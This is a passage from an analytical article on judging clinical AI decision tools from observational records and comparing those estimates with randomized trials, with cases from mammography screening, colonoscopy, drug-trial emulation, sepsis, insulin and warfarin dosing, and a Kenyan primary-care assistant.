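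A hospital can also record the human decision before anyone sees the software's output. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes breast screening in which the AI is an extra reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and the AI can then flag it for another review. The records therefore still contain the radiologists' own decision, although radiologists may read less carefully if they know the software will check their work.

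### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

The PRAIM study of German breast screening shows how hard it is to find a clean baseline among radiologists who already have the tool. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least two radiologists read each examination, and each could use either their usual software or a viewer with AI. The AI group is the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, and the control group is the other 201,079.

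The AI scored every examination in both groups and tagged 57% of them as "normal". The AI viewer also had a safety net. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, the viewer marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before choosing a viewer. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest. For much of the study, the AI viewer lacked a zoom function that helps with suspicious cases, and radiologists using different viewers found it harder to share annotations. As a result, women who were unlikely to have cancer were overrepresented in the AI group. The researchers learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis plan.

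The published counts show the effect of this selection.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal: cancers found / examinations | 20 / 154,891 | 25 / 107,164 |
| Not tagged normal: cancers found / examinations | 1,659 / 105,848 | 1,177 / 93,915 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| The same, if both groups had the same share of normal tags | 6.9 | 5.6 |

The AI's apparent advantage is much larger after this simple adjustment. But the radiologists also differed from one another, and some used the AI viewer far more than others. Eisemann and colleagues therefore estimated the probability e that an examination would be in the AI group, given its tag and the radiologists who read it. They then used overlap weighting, which gives each AI examination a weight of 1 − e and each control examination a weight of e.

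This avoids the huge weights that rare choices produce in ordinary inverse weighting. If a pair of radiologists almost always used AI, their many AI examinations get very little weight. But the result mainly describes readers and cases for which both choices were common, not the whole screening programme.

| Per 1,000 women | AI, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI, weighted | Control, weighted |
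|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, the AI group had a 17.6% higher detection rate (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and a 2.5% lower recall rate (from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher).

The "normal" tags cannot explain the change in the recall rates, because adjusting for the tags alone would widen the gap, to about 47 recalls per 1,000 with AI and 36 without. The reversal must therefore come from the adjustment for who read the images. Radiologists who often used AI apparently recalled more women in general. The conclusion that AI did not increase recalls depends on comparing these radiologists with themselves, and on the analysis accounting for why they chose the viewer.

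Some confounding may remain because the adjustment uses only two categories, "normal" and "not normal", and the second includes both slightly unusual images and obvious tumours. A radiologist who opened an obviously suspicious image might have switched to the usual software, which would make the AI group look worse than it should. But among examinations without a "normal" tag, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group, which would make AI look slightly better. Adjusting for the software's full score, which ranges from 0 to 1, would be a useful check.

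Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, in which the true effect should be zero. The estimate was 0.8%, which they interpret as showing no residual confounding. But the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis could not rule out a bias more than half as large as the main result. More reassuringly, the detection result hardly changed when they also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round.

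The safety net offers evidence that depends less on comparing the groups. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of the women involved had cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim is too strong, because another radiologist read the same images and might have found some of them. The "normal" tags may have led radiologists to miss a few cancers. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations in the AI group, but would have found 36 at the control group's rate.

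Some radiologists in the control group had already seen that an examination lacked a "normal" tag when they opened it in the usual software. Even with perfect adjustment, the control group would therefore be an imperfect guide to what radiologists would have found if the sites had never installed the AI. PRAIM still probably shows that AI helped these radiologists find more cancers, but more than half of the estimated gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive, so finding more of it may not save many lives.

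### When the human baseline moves

People who use AI on some cases may also start to perform differently on the others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and after that the software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

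| Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Three months after, with AI off | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| Three months after, with AI on | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The choice of baseline therefore reverses the apparent effect of AI. Detection with AI was 3 points higher than detection without it in the same months, but 3 points lower than the same doctors achieved before AI was introduced, though the second difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the software and paid less attention without it. They add that the same thing may have happened in the control groups of randomized trials, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

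Other explanations for the fall in detection are possible. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. Busier or more tired doctors may find fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years of experience could lose skills in three months. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase in colonoscopies to a pause in Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The patients may therefore have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex doesn't capture. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

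The right baseline depends on why detection fell. If a heavier workload lowered it, it presumably fell both with and without AI, and the fair comparison is with unaided colonoscopies in the same months. If the doctors had come to depend on AI, that comparison makes the software look better than it is, and the earlier records are a better baseline. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers describe it as hypothesis-generating.

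A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal (odds ratio 0.93, 0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but showed no clear lasting change.

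Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone. If so, a hospital deciding whether to withdraw the software should use a different baseline from one asking how doctors perform on days when it is off.

### What a deployed system should log

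Researchers can't recover most of this information later, so the software has to record it at the time of each decision.

| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
| The advice for every case, even if nobody saw it | To find similar cases with and without advice |
| What the person intended to do before seeing the advice | To tell a changed mind from an agreement |
| What appeared on the screen, when, and with what probability | To separate the effect of the advice from the choice to consult it |
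| The final decision and the reason for any override | To reveal information that the other records lack |
| The model version and alert threshold | To avoid treating several rules as one |
| The inputs as they were at that moment | To adjust for what people and software knew, not for later corrections |

Recording whether each decision matched the advice is not enough to tell whether the advice changed the decision. If the rule recommends treating 400 high-risk patients, and doctors would have treated 100 of them anyway, their decisions will match the advice for those 100 even if they never change their minds. An analyst who assumes the doctors followed the rule for those 100, and uses the other 300 to estimate what doctors do alone, will wrongly conclude that doctors never treat high-risk patients. Recording what each doctor intended to do before seeing the advice would prevent this mistake.

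PRAIM recorded more about how the AI affected radiologists' decisions than most studies could. The software also scored examinations in the control group, and the safety net appeared only after the radiologist had made an initial judgement. In the AI group, the software rated 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious. Radiologists had initially judged 2,233 of these to be unsuspicious, and they changed their minds about 1,077.

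Version numbers matter because deployed software usually changes. The PRAIM viewer was updated ten times during the study, and three of those updates changed the AI models. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, where it did not influence care. The images differed enough from earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. If a hospital doesn't record a change to the models or the threshold, an analyst may mistake it for a change in how the radiologists work.

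Hospitals also need to keep measuring what people do without the software. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. They propose this mainly to preserve doctors' skills. If a hospital chose these periods at random, the results would also provide an up-to-date baseline, although it would describe doctors who are used to having AI.

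## How often do such estimates agree with randomized trials?

We can't check the assumptions behind these estimates from the records alone, but we can test the method on questions that randomized trials have already answered. Researchers have done this more than a hundred times for drugs and other ordinary treatments, but hardly ever for a learned decision rule.

### Thirty-two drug trials

The best-known test is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, describe using American insurance claims to try to reproduce 30 finished drug trials and predict the results of two unfinished ones. They picked trials that suited the method. The claims had to show the treatments, the outcome, the main entry criteria and the key confounders, and include enough patients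 to give at least the trial's statistical power. The researchers registered each protocol before comparing any outcomes. They then matched people starting one drug with people starting another on more than 100 characteristics and compared the two groups.

They used three yes-or-no measures of agreement:

- Both results support the same conclusion about statistical significance.
- The estimate from the records lies inside the trial's 95% confidence interval.
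- The two estimates differ by no more than chance would explain.

For the last measure, they divided the difference between the estimates (usually logarithms of hazard ratios) by its standard error:

z = (θ_trial − θ_records) / √(σ²_trial + σ²_records)

Values of z between −1.96 and 1.96 count as agreement.

A trial and the matching estimate from records can pass one test of agreement and fail the others. DAPA-CKD, a trial in chronic kidney disease, found a large benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.61 (0.51 to 0.72). The estimate from the records was 0.80 (0.52 to 1.26). Chance could explain the difference, but the records estimate lies outside the trial's interval and would not have shown that the drug works. Agreement is also easy to reach when a trial is imprecise. In PRONOUNCE, one of the two trials whose results the researchers predicted, the interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, wide enough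 to include almost any plausible estimate.

| | All 32 trials | 16 closer emulations | 16 looser emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion on significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate inside the trial's interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference explainable by chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |
| Correlation between the estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

Adjusting for confounders changed the estimates substantially. For the diabetes trial EMPA-REG, the hazard ratio estimated from the records was 0.63 before matching and 0.83 after, close to the trial's 0.86.

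An emulation counted as close if the claims captured the comparison drug and the outcome reasonably well, and if the trial had none of four features that claims can't reproduce. These features were starting treatment in hospital, where claims don't record drugs; first giving everyone one of the treatments and keeping only the people who responded well; making patients stop their usual drugs at randomization; and testing drugs whose effects took a long time to appear.

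IMPACT, a trial in chronic lung disease, shows how much such features can matter. Its hazard ratio was 0.85, while the estimate from records was 1.13, and both results were statistically significant. Patients in the trial had to stop their existing maintenance treatment, and stopping can itself cause flare-ups. The trial and the records analysis may have measured different effects, so both results could be right. This problem is less serious for a decision rule, because its target trial would take place in ordinary practice.

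The advantage of close emulation is less certain than the table suggests, since Wang and Schneeweiss defined the two groups after the fact. The overall correlation also depends on a few trials, and removing one or two possible outliers changed it to between 0.44 and 0.86. Close emulation did not always reproduce the trial's result. ONTARGET found no difference between two blood-pressure treatments (1.01, 0.94 to 1.09), but the records showed a clear advantage for one of them (0.83, 0.77 to 0.90).

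### Wider comparisons and the problem of knowing the answer

Agreement is lower in a broader collection of studies. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* pooled 106 pairs of emulations and trials, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer emulations. In 79% of pairs, chance could explain the difference between the two results.

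On average, the emulations were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. The ratio of the emulation's estimate to the trial's averaged 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03). But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and a hospital usually has only one estimate to rely on. In 41% of pairs, the emulation's estimate differed from the trial's by at least 20%.

The review also covers a reanalysis of 29 RCT-DUPLICATE pairs by Heyard and colleagues, in which three of the features described above (starting in hospital, stopping usual drugs and delayed effects) explained a substantial share of the disagreements. In the review's larger collection, only delayed effects had a statistically significant association with disagreement when the reviewers considered several features together, and their model explained about 10% of the variation. We therefore can't reliably use a checklist of design features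 to decide which estimates to trust.

Every emulation in the review came after the trial it copied, so the researchers could have known the trial's result. They may have adjusted their methods to match it, or not published emulations that disagreed with it. Predictions made before a trial's result is known are better evidence, and the two in RCT-DUPLICATE agreed with their trials on all three measures. But the review also cites work by Hemkens and colleagues on 16 comparisons in which the analysis of records came before the trial, and those analyses substantially overestimated the benefits of treatment. Most older studies of this kind did not follow a target trial's protocol, so poor design may account for part of the error.

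Following a protocol doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* that a 2020 emulation comparing invasive and non-invasive treatment of heart attacks in older patients reached a different result from a 2024 trial.

### Four methods, two drugs and no correct answer

Fan and colleagues tested whether better statistical methods would help. They used British primary-care records, linked to hospital and death records, for patients whose hearts pump too weakly. Trials had shown that in such patients beta-blockers reduce mortality and digoxin doesn't affect it. For each drug, they emulated a new trial every month from 2010 to 2015, comparing patients who started the drug that month with those who didn't, and counted deaths over two years. Patients could enter several of these trials, which included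 8,076 starts of a beta-blocker and 4,377 of digoxin.

Three of the four methods (matching, inverse probability weighting and a doubly robust estimator) adjusted for 39 patient characteristics that the researchers chose, such as age, other illnesses and current drugs. The fourth used a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to process each patient's whole earlier record, and then applied a doubly robust estimator. The table gives hazard or risk ratios for death, so values below 1 mean fewer deaths with the drug.

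| | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 0.69 (0.54 to 0.88) | 0.99 (0.91 to 1.07) |
| Records, no adjustment | 1.13 (1.06 to 1.21) | 2.05 (1.92 to 2.20) |
| Matching | 1.03 (0.93 to 1.13) | 1.29 (1.17 to 1.43) |
| Weighting | 1.18 (1.08 to 1.28) | 2.30 (2.04 to 2.60) |
| Doubly robust | 1.06 (1.02 to 1.11) | 1.28 (1.25 to 1.30) |
| Transformer | 1.16 (1.03 to 1.28) | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.59) |

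All four methods missed the benefit of beta-blockers and made digoxin look harmful. Weighting gave worse estimates than no adjustment. Some patients who hadn't started a beta-blocker in one month may have started soon afterwards, which would hide part of the drug's benefit but can't explain why it appeared to cause deaths.

The most likely explanation is that doctors gave these drugs to patients who were already doing worse, for reasons the database only partly recorded. The standard grade of how much heart failure limits daily life was missing for over 95% of patients, and heart rate was missing for more than half.

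The researchers then simulated treatments and deaths for the patients in the beta-blocker analysis, with five recorded illnesses as the only confounders. The true ratio was 0.61, and the four methods gave estimates from 0.61 to 0.66. When the researchers left two of the illnesses out of the adjustment, weighting gave 0.78 and the ordinary doubly robust estimator gave 0.75. The Transformer's estimate stayed at 0.64 because its input was the whole record, which still included the two illnesses.

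This advantage is useful but limited. A better algorithm can find a recorded confounder that the analyst overlooked. But Shishir Rao, who supervised the study, said in a statement from Oxford's Nuffield Department of Women's & Reproductive Health that computation can't recover information that was never recorded.

The simulation does not prove that missing information caused the whole failure, since real prescribing depends on more than five yes-or-no illnesses. Even so, a hospital evaluating a rule would probably gain more from recording frailty, symptoms and the reasons for treatment than from replacing weighting with a Transformer. AI can help with the recording, as when the Utah bail researchers used a language model to turn officers' written accounts into facts to adjust for.

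The Oxford result is probably more relevant to learned rules than RCT-DUPLICATE is, because rules for vasopressin, dialysis and many other treatments concern whether to start treatment or wait. RCT-DUPLICATE compared people starting one drug with people starting another, so a doctor had decided that everyone needed treatment. Fan and colleagues compared starting a drug with not starting it, which they acknowledge is more vulnerable to confounding.

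### Why success with drugs does not carry over to learned rules

Even if emulated trials of drugs always agreed with randomized trials, that would be limited evidence about learned rules, because an algorithm chooses a rule because it looks good in the records. Suppose a treatment does nothing for any of ten equally large groups of patients, but information missing from the records makes it appear to lower mortality by 5 percentage points in five groups and raise it by 5 in the other five. An emulated trial comparing treating everyone with treating nobody would correctly find no effect, because the errors cancel, but an algorithm would choose to treat only the five groups that appear to benefit.

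An algorithm that learns from the same records would treat only the five groups that seem to benefit. If doctors treat half of each group, the rule appears to lower mortality by 2.5 points in every group, although its true effect is zero. Testing the rule on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the mistake, because their doctors use the same hidden information. Splitting the data removes the apparent advantage due to luck but does not correct for confounding.

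Comparisons with trials are also less informative when a rule mostly agrees with doctors, because its effect is small. Suppose a rule lowers overall mortality by 1 percentage point. A trial with 2,000 patients per arm and mortality around 20% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the trial found exactly that 1-point reduction, its interval would include both a 3-point reduction and a 1-point increase estimated from past records.

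Information missing from the record is also likely to matter most in cases where the rule and the doctors disagree, which are the only cases where the rule can change the outcome. A doctor choosing between two similar drugs may go by habit or price, but a doctor who withholds a treatment that seems appropriate from the record is more likely to have seen something that isn't in it.

In *The R.O.A.D. to clinical trial emulation*, Bertsimas, Koulouras and colleagues (2024) checked a learned rule against a randomized trial, but they needed the trial's result to build the rule. The rule was for deciding who should get chemotherapy after surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the liver. In the JCOG0603 trial, 49% of patients given chemotherapy were free of recurrence after five years, compared with 39% of those who had surgery alone. In the matched records, the figures were 34% with chemotherapy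 and 38% with surgery alone, so chemotherapy appeared to do harm.

The researchers then gave extra weight to treated patients without a recurrence until the estimate matched the trial's, and learned a rule from the result. This adjustment, which they present as a solution to unmeasured confounding, corrects the average but can't correct errors that differ between kinds of patient, and those differences determine what a rule recommends. Their first rule recommended chemotherapy for three groups of patients, two of which showed no benefit in either the records or the trial.

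### Less fluid and more vasopressor

Nobody has randomly assigned patients to either the AI Clinician or doctors. But the system tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and trials have tested that general approach.

In the ARISE FLUIDS trial, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomized 1,000 patients who arrived at emergency departments with septic shock. One group got vasopressors early and little further fluid, while the other got more fluid first and vasopressors later. Over 24 hours, the early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid, and 86.5% of its patients got a vasopressor, compared with 67.6% in the other group.

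Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital (difference 0.0, −2.7 to 2.7). Deaths within 90 days were slightly more common with early vasopressors (16.4% compared with 14.4%), but the interval for the relative risk was 0.85 to 1.54, which includes no difference. Fluid in the lungs was less common with early vasopressors (0.6% compared with 5.0%). Peake and colleagues report that an earlier trial, CLOVERS, also found that restricting fluid for 24 hours did not reduce deaths.

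These trials assigned every patient in a group to the same strategy, whereas the AI Clinician's advice varied with the patient's condition. Suppose less fluid lowers mortality by 3 percentage points in half of patients and raises it by 3 points in the other half. A trial like ARISE FLUIDS would find no overall difference, but a rule that gave less fluid only to the patients it helps would lower mortality by 1.5 points compared with either strategy. The trials also treated patients in the first hours after they reached hospital, while the AI Clinician used up to three days of intensive-care records.

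The results still make it harder to believe the original estimate, which implied that the system would roughly halve deaths. If most of that gain came from giving less fluid and more vasopressor in general, a trial of that approach should have found a large drop in mortality. ARISE FLUIDS makes such a drop very unlikely, so nearly all of the benefit would have to come from matching doses to patients. But Peake and colleagues found no meaningful variation in the effect by age, sex, severity, lactate, source of infection or earlier fluid. A rule could combine these factors in more complicated ways, but the trial gives no sign of large differences in effect between patients.

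### Rules that went on to a trial

To test agreement directly, researchers would estimate one rule's advantage from records, then randomize patients between that rule and current practice and measure the same outcome. Very few rules have been studied both ways. In the best-known cases, the system, the outcome or the kind of comparison changed between the estimate and the trial. For example, VASSPR can't be used to check the OVISS estimate because it did not test the learned rule.

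Research on insulin dosing comes fairly close to comparing such an estimate with a randomized trial. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes RL-DITR, a system that chooses insulin doses for hospital patients. In tests before the trial, it did better than junior and mid-level doctors on dosing errors and in a blinded review. Its developers then tried it on 16 patients, whose average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. But the trial had no control group, and glucose often falls in hospital when doctors adjust insulin as usual.

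A later randomized trial compared an AI insulin system called iNCDSS with senior endocrinologists over five days. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the doctors (difference 2.7 points, −2.7 to 8.0), according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. The system was therefore not much worse than specialists, which is a good result for a hospital that has few of them. But it is unclear whether iNCDSS is the same system as RL-DITR, and the trial used stronger doctors and a different measure of success than the RL-DITR estimate did.

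*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* estimates from past records that a rule called GLUCOSE outperforms clinicians at dosing insulin after heart surgery. The estimated advantage was 1.29 points on the study's reward scale in the original test and 0.39 points, or 70% less, in an outside dataset. The rule had not yet been tested in a randomized trial.

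The estimated gains for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, are larger. Doctors adjust the dose according to a blood test, the INR, because too much warfarin can cause bleeding and too little can let clots form. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Warfarin Discharge Dose* describes a Chinese study of a learned dosing rule for patients who had received new heart valves. Patients counted as excellent responders if their INR never went above 3.0 and was in the target range at discharge. The study estimated that 80.8% would meet this definition under the rule, compared with 41.6% under clinicians.

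*AI-WAR* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a different warfarin system, partly in a randomized trial of 624 patients, and concludes that the system increases the time patients spend in the target range. This is encouraging for AI dosing in general, but it can't confirm the 80.8%. The system also includes remote follow-up, which might improve warfarin treatment even without the dosing model.

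Better INR results don't necessarily mean fewer strokes or bleeds. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* reviewed 14 studies. Only three reported any safety outcomes, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding.

The most closely matched pair of studies concerns advice from a language model, though the first was a live comparison and not an estimate from past records. AI Consult checks clinicians' notes during visits at Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Kenya, and shows a red alert if it finds a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI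 group and 4.3% in the group without it said they weren't feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of AI Consult at the same chain, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Experts were again more likely to rate the recorded treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratio 1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for treatment failure with the tool was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish whether the tool helped patients.

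The two studies therefore agree quite well, as both found better-rated care and no clear improvement in patients' outcomes. In both, however, experts rated the care from clinicians' notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write better notes, so the ratings may have improved more than the care did. Clinicians also often ignored the advice. In 1,000 visits with red alerts, they followed it fully in 19.5% and not at all in 23.2%, although experts considered more than 90% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. There is still no evidence that the drop in treatment errors came with a similar drop in treatment failures.
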